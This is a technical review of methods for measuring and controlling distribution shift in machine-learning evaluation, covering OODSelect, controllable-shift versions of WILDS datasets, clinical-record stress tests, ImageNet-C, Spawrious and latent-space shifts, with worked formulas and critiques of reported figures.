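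Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, introduced a method called OODSelect to search for such subsets without knowing in advance what defines them. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each model classified correctly. OODSelect then looks for a subset of a chosen size $S$ on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with ID accuracy. Each example $j$ gets a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and the method adjusts the weights to minimize

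$$\text{corr}\big(A_{\text{ID}},A_{\text{OOD}}^{s}\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2,$$

where $A_{\text{OOD}}^{s}$ is accuracy on the weighted examples and both accuracies are probit-transformed. The second term keeps the subset close to size $S$. A negative correlation means that models with higher ID accuracy tend to do worse on the selected examples.

The table shows the largest reported subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. A few unusual models can change a Pearson correlation a lot, whereas Spearman correlation uses only the models' ranks.

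| OOD test set | Examples | Pearson, all examples | Largest subset | Pearson, subset | Spearman, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |

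Only the chest X-ray dataset, which is not part of WILDS, has a subset with more than half of its examples. The CivilComments subset could possibly be larger than 25,000 examples, since the next size in the results is 50,000, where the correlation is strongly positive.

The evidence for hospital 5 is weaker than the Pearson correlation suggests. On the 60,000 patches, the Spearman correlation is slightly positive, so a few unusual models probably produced the negative Pearson correlation. The largest subset for which both correlations are below −0.3 has 15,000 patches, about 10% of the total. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write that switching to Spearman correlation leaves their conclusions unchanged, which is true of the chest X-rays but not of the 60,000 patches.

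These are also not the official WILDS test patches. Both hospitals have more patches than the official test or validation hospital, so they must be two of the three that WILDS normally uses for training. This may partly explain why the correlations on all examples are so high, even though Miller and colleagues found no precise linear trend on the official split.

### Whether the selection exaggerates the effect

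OODSelect searches for negative correlations, and with enough examples to choose from, it could produce them by picking examples that the better models got wrong by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues divided the models at random, using 60% to select the examples, 20% to choose the best version of the selection, and the remaining 20% to calculate the reported correlations. Chance errors by particular models would not recur in models that played no part in the selection.

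They repeated the test with separate families of networks, for example selecting images with ResNets and evaluating with vision transformers, because similar architectures might still share mistakes. This changed the strength of the correlations but not the overall conclusion. Random subsets of the same sizes generally kept a positive correlation. Choosing the images whose CLIP features were least like those of the training images didn't reproduce the effect either.

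They also had to rule out the possibility that the selected examples were difficult or wrongly labelled. On a wrongly labelled patch, a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. For comparison, they took the examples that models misclassified most often and usually found correlations near zero. Many of these correlations are exactly zero, probably because every model got every example wrong, which makes the comparison uninformative. At hospital 5, the correlations for the 2,500 most often misclassified patches were −0.48 (Pearson) and −0.74 (Spearman), so difficulty or labelling errors could explain some of the effect there.

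None of these checks deals with the size of the subsets, which is easy to misread. Before the probit transform, the covariance between ID accuracy and accuracy on a subset is an average over its examples:

$$\text{Cov}(A_{\text{ID}},A_S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\text{Cov}(A_{\text{ID}},z_j),$$

where $z_j$ is 1 for a model that gets example $j$ right and 0 otherwise. Take 100 X-rays. On 10 of them better models do worse, on 60 all models do equally well, and on 30 better models do better. The first two groups together form a subset of 70 with a negative correlation, although better models do worse on only 10 X-rays. So the 77% figure doesn't mean that better models were worse for 77% of patients. A correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy is lost, which could be ten points or a tenth of a point.

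The subsets seem to have some structure. In Terra Incognita, an older dataset of camera-trap wildlife photos, the selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the rejected ones showed bobcats centred in the frame in daylight. In the chest X-ray subset, the share of images with no abnormal finding was almost the same as in the full set, but a category of pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, was more common. Camelyon17 has too little information about its patches for a similar explanation.

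The effect depends on how the models were trained. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tested zero-shot classification with models that connect images with text. Among these models, those with higher ID accuracy also tended to be more accurate on the selected examples, with a correlation of at least 0.62 on every dataset and 1.00 on Camelyon17. This doesn't prove that the models are robust, because their pre-training data may have included both the ID and the OOD images, or neither.

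Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues have released their subsets, so a tester can score a new model on them without training hundreds of others. It is best to report that score next to the ordinary average, since nobody knows how common these examples will be once the model is in use. MIT LIDS, in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, adds that if a hospital finds a subset on which its model does badly, it can use that subset to improve the model for its own patients.

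### Different shifts of similar strength

*OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes diversity shift from correlation shift. In diversity shift, new features appear, such as a new scanner's colours. In correlation shift, familiar features relate to the label differently, as when a chest tube no longer indicates a collapsed lung. According to *OoD Bench*, researchers had long concentrated on datasets dominated by diversity shift. A method that copes well with new colours might not help when a chest tube becomes misleading, however mild or severe either shift is.

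How well ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy can depend on the kind of random noise used to create the shift. Miller and colleagues added noise to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos of animals and vehicles. When the noise was equally strong in every direction, a linear fit between ID and OOD accuracy had an $R^2$ of only 0.44. $R^2$ rose to 0.93 when they used noise of similar overall strength but with the same covariance as the photos, so that neighbouring pixels tended to change together. Testing only the second kind would have suggested that ID accuracy is a reliable guide to accuracy on noisy photos.

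## Controlling the shift by resampling real data

Even if a tester can't adjust the difference between two hospitals, they can choose which real examples go into the training set. Removing more of the tumour patches from one hospital and more of the normal patches from the other makes the hospital a stronger clue to the label, without altering any images.

In 2022, Shi and colleagues applied this idea to two WILDS datasets. The resulting versions, Camelyon17-CS and FMoW-CS (CS for "controllable shift"), let a tester set the strength of a spurious correlation between domain and label.

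### How the resampling works

The method first pairs domains with labels. Camelyon17-CS pairs two of the three training hospitals with normal tissue and the third with tumours. FMoW-CS pairs each of the 62 land uses with one of the five regions, for example golf courses with the Americas and shopping malls with Oceania.

A coefficient $r$ sets how closely the training data follow the pairing. At $r=1$, the training set contains only paired examples, so every golf course in it is in the Americas. For $r=0.5$ and $r=0$, Shi and colleagues mix in examples that break the pairing, then subsample to match the size of the $r=1$ training set. The OOD test set is the same for every value of $r$.

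Take a training set of 1,000 patches, half of them from hospital A and half from hospital B, with equal numbers of normal and tumour patches. If A goes with normal tissue and B with tumours, each paired cell contains $250(1+r)$ patches and each of the others $250(1-r)$:

| $r$ | A, normal | A, tumour | B, normal | B, tumour | Training accuracy from the hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% |
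| 0.5 | 375 | 125 | 125 | 375 | 75% |
| 1 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 100% |

The usual correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no variables confirms the middle row:

$$\frac{375\times375-125\times125}{500\times500}=0.5.$$

The paper's appendix lists the pairings and requires equal sizes, but it gives no formula for $r$, so the counts at 0.5 are an interpretation. Those counts also fit a second natural reading, in which half of the training data follows the pairing and the other half is sampled without regard to it. The coefficient can't be the share of patches that follow the pairing, because $r=0$ would then mean a perfect correlation in the opposite direction.

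At $r=0.5$, a network that recognizes only the hospital gets a quarter of the training patches wrong, so it can still reduce its training error by learning what tumours look like. At $r=1$ it makes no training errors, so the step from 0.5 to 1 may matter much more than the step from 0 to 0.5. Shi and colleagues saw this on CdSprites, a set of computer-drawn shapes whose colour can correlate with their form. A classifier on features from supervised training identified the shapes perfectly at correlations of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but was right only 44.0% of the time at 1, where chance is 33.3%.

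### Supervised and unsupervised training as the correlation grows

The experiments compared three families of training methods. Supervised methods, such as ERM, use the labels. The self-supervised methods (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL) use no labels and train a network to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image. Autoencoders compress an image into a short list of features and reconstruct the image from it. Shi and colleagues expected the two unsupervised families to depend less on spurious correlations, because their features have to represent the whole image, while a supervised network can ignore the tissue once the stain predicts the label.

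The table gives OOD accuracy, averaged over the methods in each family. As in WILDS, the FMoW scores are for the worst region.

| Dataset | Version | Supervised | Self-supervised | Autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Original | 86.8 | 89.8 | 86.9 |
| Camelyon17-CS | $r=0.5$ | 81.5 | 85.7 | 86.3 |
| Camelyon17-CS | $r=1$ | 73.4 | 80.9 | 83.1 |
| FMoW | Original | 35.6 | 29.6 | 22.8 |
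| FMoW-CS | $r=0.5$ | 32.3 | 30.0 | 20.5 |
| FMoW-CS | $r=1$ | 25.7 | 26.9 | 18.3 |

Supervised learning leads self-supervised learning by 6.0 points on the original FMoW but trails it by 1.2 points at $r=1$. On Camelyon17, it trails by 3.0 points on the original dataset and by 7.5 points at $r=1$. The paper's text gives the two deficits at $r=1$ as 2 and 10 points, which doesn't match its tables.

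The correlation hurts supervised learning more than self-supervised learning. The original datasets are larger than the resampled ones, so the fairest comparison is between $r=0.5$ and $r=1$, which have the same number of examples. From $r=0.5$ to $r=1$, supervised learning loses 8.1 points on Camelyon17-CS and 6.6 on FMoW-CS, while self-supervised learning loses 4.8 and 3.1.

The change in ranking on FMoW is less certain, since each method had only three runs. At $r=1$, SimSiam's lead over supervised learning is more than three standard errors, but the leads of SimCLR and BYOL are less than 1.5. On Camelyon17-CS, the self-supervised average combines very different results. SimCLR scored 85.8% at $r=1$, while BYOL scored 74.8%, hardly better than supervised learning.

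### The classifier trained on test-domain data

Every classifier scored in that table had access to labelled data from the test domain. Shi and colleagues trained the backbone, the part of the network that produces features, on the training domains only. They then froze it and trained a new head, the linear classifier on top of the backbone, on 10% of the OOD test set. They evaluated on the other 90% and rotated the split ten times. For Camelyon17, the head is trained on about 8,500 labelled patches from the test hospital.

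A head can pick up a spurious correlation even when the backbone's features contain everything needed to avoid it, so this step trains a new head to test what information the features hold. But the score no longer measures domain generalization, because a hospital without labelled slides could not train such a head. The paper also doesn't mention splitting the data by slide, so the head may have trained on patches from the same slides as the evaluation patches.

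Let $h_{\text{ID}}$ be the head trained on the training domains and $h_{\text{OOD}}$ the one trained on test-domain data. Shi and colleagues split the ordinary drop in accuracy into two parts:

$$A_{\text{ID}}(h_{\text{ID}})-A_{\text{OOD}}(h_{\text{ID}})=\underbrace{A_{\text{ID}}(h_{\text{ID}})-A_{\text{OOD}}(h_{\text{OOD}})}_{\text{shift sensitivity}}+\underbrace{A_{\text{OOD}}(h_{\text{OOD}})-A_{\text{OOD}}(h_{\text{ID}})}_{\text{linear-head bias}}.$$

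They call the left side effective robustness. Miller and colleagues use the same term for a different quantity, the distance from a fitted line.

Subtracting the linear-head bias from the published scores gives the accuracy with the ordinary head, which is what a user without labels from the new domain would get:

| Dataset | Version | Supervised | Self-supervised | Autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
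| Camelyon17 | Original | 79.4 | 81.0 | 55.2 |
| Camelyon17-CS | $r=0.5$ | 78.1 | 77.8 | 65.6 |
| Camelyon17-CS | $r=1$ | 67.5 | 76.8 | 65.1 |
| FMoW | Original | 28.7 | 22.3 | 15.5 |
| FMoW-CS | $r=0.5$ | 26.3 | 23.3 | 17.5 |
| FMoW-CS | $r=1$ | 20.4 | 19.7 | 14.9 |

With the ordinary head, supervised learning stays ahead on FMoW at every setting, although its lead shrinks from 6.4 points to 0.7. On Camelyon17-CS at $r=1$, the advantage of self-supervised learning grows to 9.3 points, and autoencoders drop from first place to last.

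Shift sensitivity can therefore make a model look much more robust than it is. On the original Camelyon17, the autoencoders have an average sensitivity of −0.2 points, which suggests that the shift to the new hospital doesn't hurt their performance. But with the ordinary head, their accuracy falls from 86.7% at the training hospitals to 55.2% at the new one, which is barely better than guessing.

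Shift sensitivity can also fall because a model has become worse on familiar data, rather than more robust. For supervised learning on FMoW, it drops from 37.7 points on the original dataset to 25.1 at $r=0.5$ and 12.3 at $r=1$. Over the same range, ID accuracy, calculated by adding shift sensitivity to the OOD score, falls from 73.3% to 57.4% and then to 38.0%. Shi and colleagues attribute this fall in accuracy to the subsampling. At $r=1$, FMoW-CS can include images of each land use from only one region, so it discards much of the training data.

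### What resampling leaves unchanged

Setting $r$ to 0 doesn't remove the shift. Shi and colleagues point out in a footnote that the test patches still come from a hospital that supplied no training data, and the satellite test images still come from later years. A curve of accuracy against $r$ therefore begins at an unknown degree of shift. Shi and colleagues also plot the results for $r=0$ without giving exact values.

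The amount of data limits how much a tester can control the shift by resampling. If half of each hospital's patches contain tumour, the pairing in Camelyon17-CS keeps only half of the training set, and the versions with lower correlations have to be cut to the same size. Equal sizes make the three versions comparable, but models trained on any of them may score lower than models trained on the full dataset.

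The correlation may also have less effect than its value suggests. At $r=1$, a model can score perfectly on the ID test set just by recognizing the hospital, because that set has the same correlation as the training set. Yet the published figures imply that supervised learning's ID accuracy on Camelyon17-CS was 94.7% at $r=0.5$ and only 84.1% at $r=1$. Two choices in the experiment may have weakened the shortcut. Shi and colleagues randomly changed the colours of the training images, which hides some of the stain, and they chose settings and stopping points using a separate OOD validation hospital, which favours models that don't rely on the shortcut.

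Most importantly, $r$ controls a correlation that the experimenter added, while the difference between the hospitals stays the same. Resampling doesn't make any slide look more or less like those from the test hospital. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) tested the features of 20 pathology models on Camelyon data. A simple nearest-neighbour classifier using these features identified the hospital with 91–100% balanced accuracy, about as well as it told tumour from normal tissue (93–99%).

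A model can detect the hospital without relying on it to predict the diagnosis. To measure which signal is stronger, Grisi and colleagues compare each patch's distance to patches of the same tissue type from other hospitals with its distance to patches of the other tissue type from the same hospital. For the typical patch, tissue type was the stronger signal in 13 of the 20 models and the hospital in seven. The hospital was stronger for at least some patches in every model, from 9.2% of them in GenBio-PathFM to 99.3% in Hibou-L. Models in which tissue type was more dominant also tended to lose less accuracy when the researchers trained classifiers on data with a hospital–label correlation. The same value of $r$ can therefore reduce accuracy much more in one model than in another.

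### Five correlations and a test set without one

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, avoid the unknown starting point by drawing the training and test slides from the same two hospitals. Hospital and diagnosis are uncorrelated in the test slides. When they are also uncorrelated in the training slides, there is no deliberate shift, and any loss in performance after a correlation is added to the training slides comes from that correlation. The experiment does not test how a model would perform at a third hospital.

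They define the correlation with Cramér's V, which also works for more than two hospitals or labels:

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{M\min(|Y|-1,|H|-1)}},\qquad \chi^2=\sum_{y,h}\frac{(O_{yh}-E_{yh})^2}{E_{yh}}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of training slides, $|Y|$ and $|H|$ are the numbers of labels and hospitals, $O_{yh}$ is the number of slides with label $y$ from hospital $h$, and $E_{yh}$ is the number expected if label and hospital were unrelated. For the 1,000 patches above at $r=0.5$, every cell differs from its expected 250 by 125, so $\chi^2=250$ and $V=\sqrt{250/1{,}000}=0.5$, which equals $r$.

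The experiment used five levels of $V$ (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) on four cancer datasets. Six frozen foundation models turned the patches of each slide into features, and a small trained network combined the features into one prediction per slide. Carretero and colleagues repeated each setting with ten random training samples in each of five divisions of the data. They summarize the results by the area under the curve of balanced accuracy against $V$, which for five equally spaced levels is

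$$\frac14\left(\frac{B_0}{2}+B_{0.25}+B_{0.5}+B_{0.75}+\frac{B_1}{2}\right).$$

The table shows this area with ABMIL, which was on average the better of their two combining networks. CAMELYON16 is an older collection of lymph-node slides from two hospitals.

| Foundation model | Average of four datasets | CAMELYON16 |
|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 85.0 | 79.1 |
| KEEP | 76.5 | 54.8 |
| Virchow2 | 72.2 | 65.5 |
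| UNI2 | 71.9 | 63.6 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 67.7 | 56.2 |
| Kaiko | 67.3 | 61.6 |

Accuracy generally fell as the correlation rose. CONCH and KEEP, which were trained on text as well as images, lost little accuracy on one of the breast-cancer datasets even at high values of $V$. Their features were also the least dominated by the hospital.

The area alone doesn't show how steeply accuracy falls. A model with 75% accuracy at every level has an area of 75, and so does one that falls in a straight line from 100% to 50%. KEEP's 54.8 on CAMELYON16 could mean that it relied on the shortcut or that its accuracy was already low at the first level. KEEP had the highest score in the zero-shot test that probably used Camelyon17, though classifying a whole slide is a different task from classifying a patch. Papers that report the area should also report the five accuracies.

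Carretero and colleagues also tried ComBat, a standard correction that removes hospital-specific differences in the average and spread of each feature. ComBat lowered the area in 34 of 48 comparisons and raised it in 14, with an average change of −0.63 points. They list the small training sets as a limitation. In one dataset, the rarer cancer type has only 18 slides from one hospital and 21 from the other, so a perfect correlation leaves at most 21 examples of it, before any go to the test set.

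### Shifts injected into clinical records

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) predates Camelyon17-CS and uses patient records. The main task was to predict from the first 48 hours of data whether an intensive-care patient would die in hospital. The data covered 30,680 patients, and the models were trained on three US regions (the Midwest, West and Northeast) and tested on the South. Patients with no recorded region served as a validation domain.

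This dataset is a clean starting point because the natural shift did not measurably hurt performance. ERM scored 0.879 in the South, compared with 0.852 for a model trained there. The score is the ranking measure that *Wild-Time* used for predicting deaths in hospital, scaled so that guessing gives 0.5.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues added a feature that was a copy of the label with some of its values flipped. They varied the average share of flips in training, with regions spaced 10 percentage points apart. In the South they flipped 90%, so a feature that mostly matched the label in training was usually wrong there. In the validation domain they flipped 50%, which made the feature useless. The last two columns show the best of seven other training methods, including CORAL, IRM and Group DRO.

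| Average share of flips in training | ERM, chosen on training regions | ERM, chosen on validation domain | Best other, training regions | Best other, validation domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.305 | 0.678 | 0.400 | 0.733 |
| 30% | 0.694 | 0.697 | 0.726 | 0.757 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.872 | 0.868 |
| No added feature | 0.879 | 0.871 | 0.876 | 0.869 |

When the feature was strongly predictive in training, ERM did far worse than guessing in the South. Selecting the model on the validation domain raised ERM's score by 0.373, several times as much as any change of training method did. This kind of selection only works if the tester has a domain where the spurious correlation is already weaker, as Zhang and colleagues had arranged.

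In a second experiment, they added noise to the patients' recorded weight. The noise depended on whether the patient died, and this relationship was reversed in the South. ERM scored between 0.209 and 0.556, again with the model chosen on the training regions. At the weaker of two average noise levels, making the training regions differ more from one another raised ERM's score from 0.388 to 0.556. A correlation that varies between regions is easier to recognize as unreliable, so its average strength isn't enough to predict how much it harms performance.

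A third experiment changed only which patients were included. Zhang and colleagues set target death rates for men and women in each region, such as 80% and 5% in the Midwest and 10% and 50% in the South. ERM's score fell to 0.766 when the model did not receive the patient's gender and to 0.652 when it did. On chest X-rays, with milder differences in pneumonia rates, including gender slightly raised ERM's score, from 0.640 to 0.669. None of the other methods consistently beat ERM in these tests or produced a model that was both fairer and more accurate. Death rates like those set for the Midwest are far outside what a hospital would see, so these stress tests do not predict how the models would perform in practice.

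### Changing the label proportions

Resampling can also change how common each label is. *RLSbench* (2023) varied the label proportions in the test domain to evaluate domain-adaptation methods, which use unlabelled test data. These methods often beat a model trained only on the labelled training data when the proportions stayed the same, but did worse than it when the proportions changed severely, a failure that a test at unchanged proportions would have missed. Balancing the labels during training and adjusting the classifier to the estimated new proportions restored the advantage of several methods.

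On iWildCam, Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, added a change in label proportions to the existing change of cameras. They studied conformal prediction, in which a model gives a set of possible labels that should contain the true one a chosen share of the time, here 90%. The new proportions came from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of shares that sum to one. If a class originally has share $p$, its new share has

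$$\text{mean } p\quad\text{and standard deviation}\quad\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{\gamma+1}},$$

so a smaller $\gamma$ gives larger changes. For a class with a third of the photos, the standard deviation is about 14 percentage points at $\gamma=10$ and 33 at $\gamma=1$.

Changing the cameras alone lowered coverage, the share of sets that contain the true label, from the intended 90% to 79.6%. When the label proportions changed too, average coverage was 82.5%, but the standard deviation between repeats rose from 3.1 to 8.2 points. The added harm doesn't show in the average because overall coverage is the average of the classes' coverages, weighted by their shares. The new shares equal the old ones on average, so good and bad draws tend to cancel out. A better analysis would plot each draw's coverage against how far its label proportions moved.

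Correia and Louizos used only $\gamma=10$. They sampled without replacement, and lower values could leave fewer than 50 examples, too few for a stable result. iWildCam has many rare species, so a tester who wants a large share of one of them soon runs out of photos.

### Several shifts at once

Datasets with detailed annotations allow a tester to add shifts one at a time and then combine them. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, used five such datasets, including photos of faces annotated with hair colour, hairstyle and smiling. They created three kinds of shift by choosing which images to include in training:

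| Shift | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute goes with the label in 99% of images | No correlation |
| Low data drift | Some values of an attribute are rare | All values equally common |
| Unseen data shift | Some values of an attribute are missing | All values equally common |

With three attributes per dataset, there are nine ways to apply a single shift and 24 ways to combine two or three. This gives 33 cases per dataset and 165 in all. Jeon and colleagues added iWildCam, FMoW and Camelyon17 with their original splits, and trained more than 100,000 models to compare 26 methods.

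Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones, but their effects weren't additive. A spurious correlation was the hardest single shift, and adding a second kind of shift to it hardly lowered accuracy further. Jeon and colleagues also report that methods that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the others, which is more encouraging than Wiles and colleagues' finding that the best method varied.

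The ranking of the three kinds of shift depends on how strong each one was. Jeon and colleagues set the correlation at 99% and didn't vary it. A 70% correlation might have done less harm than removing an attribute value altogether. Their design controls which shifts are present, but showing that one kind is harder than another would require testing each at several strengths. Limited data also meant that they could keep the training sets the same size across all the combinations on only two of the datasets.

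The study concludes that simple image augmentation and pre-training are the most effective tools, on real data as well as on the controlled datasets. Its averages support this for pre-training, but only partly for augmentation:

| Training | Controlled datasets | iWildCam, FMoW and Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 from scratch | 62.4 | 53.9 |
| With augmentation, average of four kinds | 69.8 | 51.2 |
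| ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet | 81.5 | 61.6 |
| Pre-trained, with augmentation | 83.7 | 68.3 |

For networks trained from scratch, augmentation raised accuracy by 7.4 points on the controlled datasets but lowered it by 2.7 points on the three from WILDS. Someone who tested only on the controlled shifts would have wrongly expected augmentation to improve accuracy on the WILDS datasets.

### Holding out the extreme cases

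A tester can also sort real examples along a chosen scale and hold out one end for testing. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) does this with about 45,000 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo's vehicles. The model's task is to predict where road users will go next. One function describes each scene, for example by a number, and another decides which scenes to hold out, so the same recordings can supply many different shifts.

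Three tests each hold out about 15% of the scenes. The first holds out the scenes with the most background road users, those that don't affect the vehicle's behaviour, and deletes these road users from the test scenes. The second holds out the scenes with the highest safety-relevance scores. The third turns each road map into a network of connected points, groups similar networks, and holds out the most distinctive groups. A random split serves as a comparison.

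The table shows the average change in error from familiar to held-out scenes for five models. Each model predicts six possible paths, and the position error is the distance between the true final position and the closest of the six.

| Held-out scenes | Change in position error | Change in collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Most background road users | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| Highest safety relevance | +10.9% | +25.6% |
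| Distinctive road layouts | +13.0% | −5.4% |

Of the three tests, the safety test caused the smallest increase in position error but the largest increase in predicted paths that come too close to another road user. Which shift is worst therefore depends on the metric.

Navarro and colleagues attribute all the differences to the shifts because they trained every model once on each split. But with only one run per split, random variation between runs could explain some of the differences, and the held-out scenes may be harder or easier for any model. The distinctive layouts are mostly long, straight roads, and the simplest model, which receives no information about the map or other road users, had a 4.6% lower position error there than on familiar scenes. A comparison model trained on scenes similar to the held-out ones would help separate their difficulty from the effect of the shift.

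"Controlled" in the name refers to the choice of scale, since the share of held-out scenes is always about the same. The safety scores could also be used to vary the degree of shift. A tester could train on the scenes below the 85th percentile and report errors separately for the 85th to 90th, 90th to 95th and 95th to 100th. Each band would have about 2,250 scenes, so the same trained model could be tested on three ordered degrees of a real shift without generating new scenes.

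## Controlling the shift by altering or generating data

Resampling leaves the images unchanged, so a tester who wants to make a slide look slightly more like those from another hospital has to alter existing images or generate new ones. Some methods add noise to a photo, and others use a generative model or simulator to change the weather, the artistic style or the scene in front of a robot. These methods give testers much more control over the shift than WILDS does, but the artificial change may differ from the one a model will encounter in use.

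### Corruptions at five severities

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation photos at five severities each, producing 75 altered versions of each photo. Researchers are supposed to keep these corruptions out of training so that they remain unfamiliar to the model.

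The usual score for a corruption $c$ adds a model's error rates $E_{s,c}$ at the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The division keeps corruptions that are hard for any model, such as fog, from dominating the average over all 15. But the sum hides how the errors grow with severity, as these invented error rates show:

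| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 350 |
| Model A | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 250 |
| Model B | 25 | 25 | 30 | 80 | 90 | 250 |

Both models have a corruption error of 250/350, or 71%, although B is better at the three milder severities and much worse at the other two. A tester already has all five error rates, so reporting them separately requires no more testing. The ranking of real models can also change with severity, as Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) found in *CNS-Bench* when they tested several architectures at seven levels of the contrast corruption.

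Corruption error also mixes robustness with ordinary accuracy. ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on unaltered photos, but its average corruption error was 76.7% of AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative version, which subtracts each model's error on unaltered photos before summing. By that measure, robustness had not improved from AlexNet to ResNet and may have declined slightly.

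### Dogs on chosen backgrounds

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) uses generated training and test images to control a spurious correlation between dog breed and background. The task is to tell four breeds apart, and the images have six backgrounds, such as desert, jungle and snow. The researchers made the images with Stable Diffusion, a model that turns text descriptions into images. They then used a second model to caption each image and discarded images whose captions lacked key words such as "dog". The dataset has about 152,000 images.

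In one version, 97% of the bulldogs in the first training domain are in a desert and 3% are on a beach, while in the second domain the split is 87% and 13%. The other breeds are split in the same proportions, each between its own usual background and the beach. In the test set, every bulldog appears on dirt, which was the Labradors' usual background in training, so a network that relies on the background will misclassify the bulldogs as Labradors. Another type of test links two breeds with two backgrounds and the other two breeds with two other backgrounds, then swaps the backgrounds between the two pairs of breeds at test time.

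Each type has an easy, a medium and a hard version, but these are not three settings of one dial. The shares are the same in all three versions, and only the combinations of breeds and backgrounds differ. Lynch and colleagues chose the combinations by how well ERM did on them and offer no theoretical reason for the differences in difficulty. The table shows test accuracy for a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet:

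| Version | ERM | CORAL | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single backgrounds, easy | 77.5 | 89.7 | 80.6 |
| Single backgrounds, medium | 76.6 | 81.1 | 76.0 |
| Single backgrounds, hard | 71.3 | 79.7 | 77.0 |
| Paired backgrounds, easy | 83.8 | 81.3 | 80.0 |
| Paired backgrounds, medium | 53.1 | 65.2 | 61.0 |
| Paired backgrounds, hard | 58.7 | 68.0 | 60.9 |

ERM did better on the hard version with paired backgrounds than on the medium one. With a smaller network, ResNet-18, it did worse on the hard version (47.0%) than on the medium one (51.4%), as intended, so a difficulty label derived from one network's errors may not hold for another.

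CORAL beat ERM on five of the six versions of Spawrious, although it had scored below ERM on seven of the nine WILDS datasets on which Koh and colleagues tested it. One possible reason is that every training domain in Spawrious contains the breeds in equal numbers, so CORAL can penalize background features without discouraging features of the dogs. This can't be the whole explanation, because Camelyon17 is balanced too and CORAL did badly there. Success on a spurious correlation that researchers constructed is also weak evidence that a method will help at a new hospital.

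Spawrious has 3,168 images for each combination of breed and background that it uses, so a tester could control the degree of shift by varying the share of a breed's training images that have a particular background, for example 50%, 70% and 90%.

### Regions of a generator's latent space

A generative model can also supply whole training and test sets whose overlap is known. It turns a latent code, which is a list of random numbers, into an image, and a small change in the code makes a small change in the image. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, drew the codes for training images from one region of the latent space and the codes for test images from another. They define the intensity of the shift as

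$$\mathcal I=1-\frac{|S_{\text{train}}\cap S_{\text{shift}}|}{|S_{\text{shift}}|},$$

where $S_{\text{train}}$ and $S_{\text{shift}}$ are the supports of the two distributions, meaning the sets of images that each can produce. If every test image could also have occurred in training, the intensity is 0. It approaches 1 as the overlap disappears.

Codes scaled to the same length lie on a sphere. In the "overlap" shift, the training codes come from one hemisphere and the test codes from the same hemisphere turned by an angle $\theta$. The turn moves a wedge of angle $\theta$ outside the original hemisphere, which spans 180°, so

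$$\mathcal I=\frac{\theta}{180^\circ}.$$

A turn of 45° gives an intensity of 0.25, and a turn of 90° gives 0.5.

The formula doesn't account for how often each image occurs, and Friedman and Chowers note that it works best for distributions that are close to uniform. Their own method for creating the overlap shift produces a distribution that is far from uniform. They take a random direction and move it halfway towards the centre of the hemisphere. The latent codes for their smaller images have 3,072 dimensions, where a random direction is almost always about 90° from the centre, so nearly all the training codes end up about 45° from it. After a 45° turn, the test codes lie about 60° from the original centre. The two sets of codes therefore hardly overlap in practice, and the value of 0.25 describes the hemispheres rather than the images used to test the classifiers.

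Friedman and Chowers also used an "extend" shift, which enlarges the region beyond the training hemisphere, and a "truncation" shift, which multiplies the codes by a growing factor. Truncation seemed to reduce accuracy the most, but at a factor of 1.1 the generator produced ImageNet-like pictures with such strong artefacts that the researchers usually left them out.

They also measured the shift between the images themselves with a nearest-neighbour distance:

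$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ \min_{j}\ d(x_i,y_j),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_M$ are the test images, the $y_j$ are the training images and $d$ is the distance between two images. The formula finds the distance from each test image to the most similar training image, then averages those distances. The result depends partly on the size of the training set. Adding images from the same region tends to bring the nearest neighbour closer, even though the distributions haven't changed.

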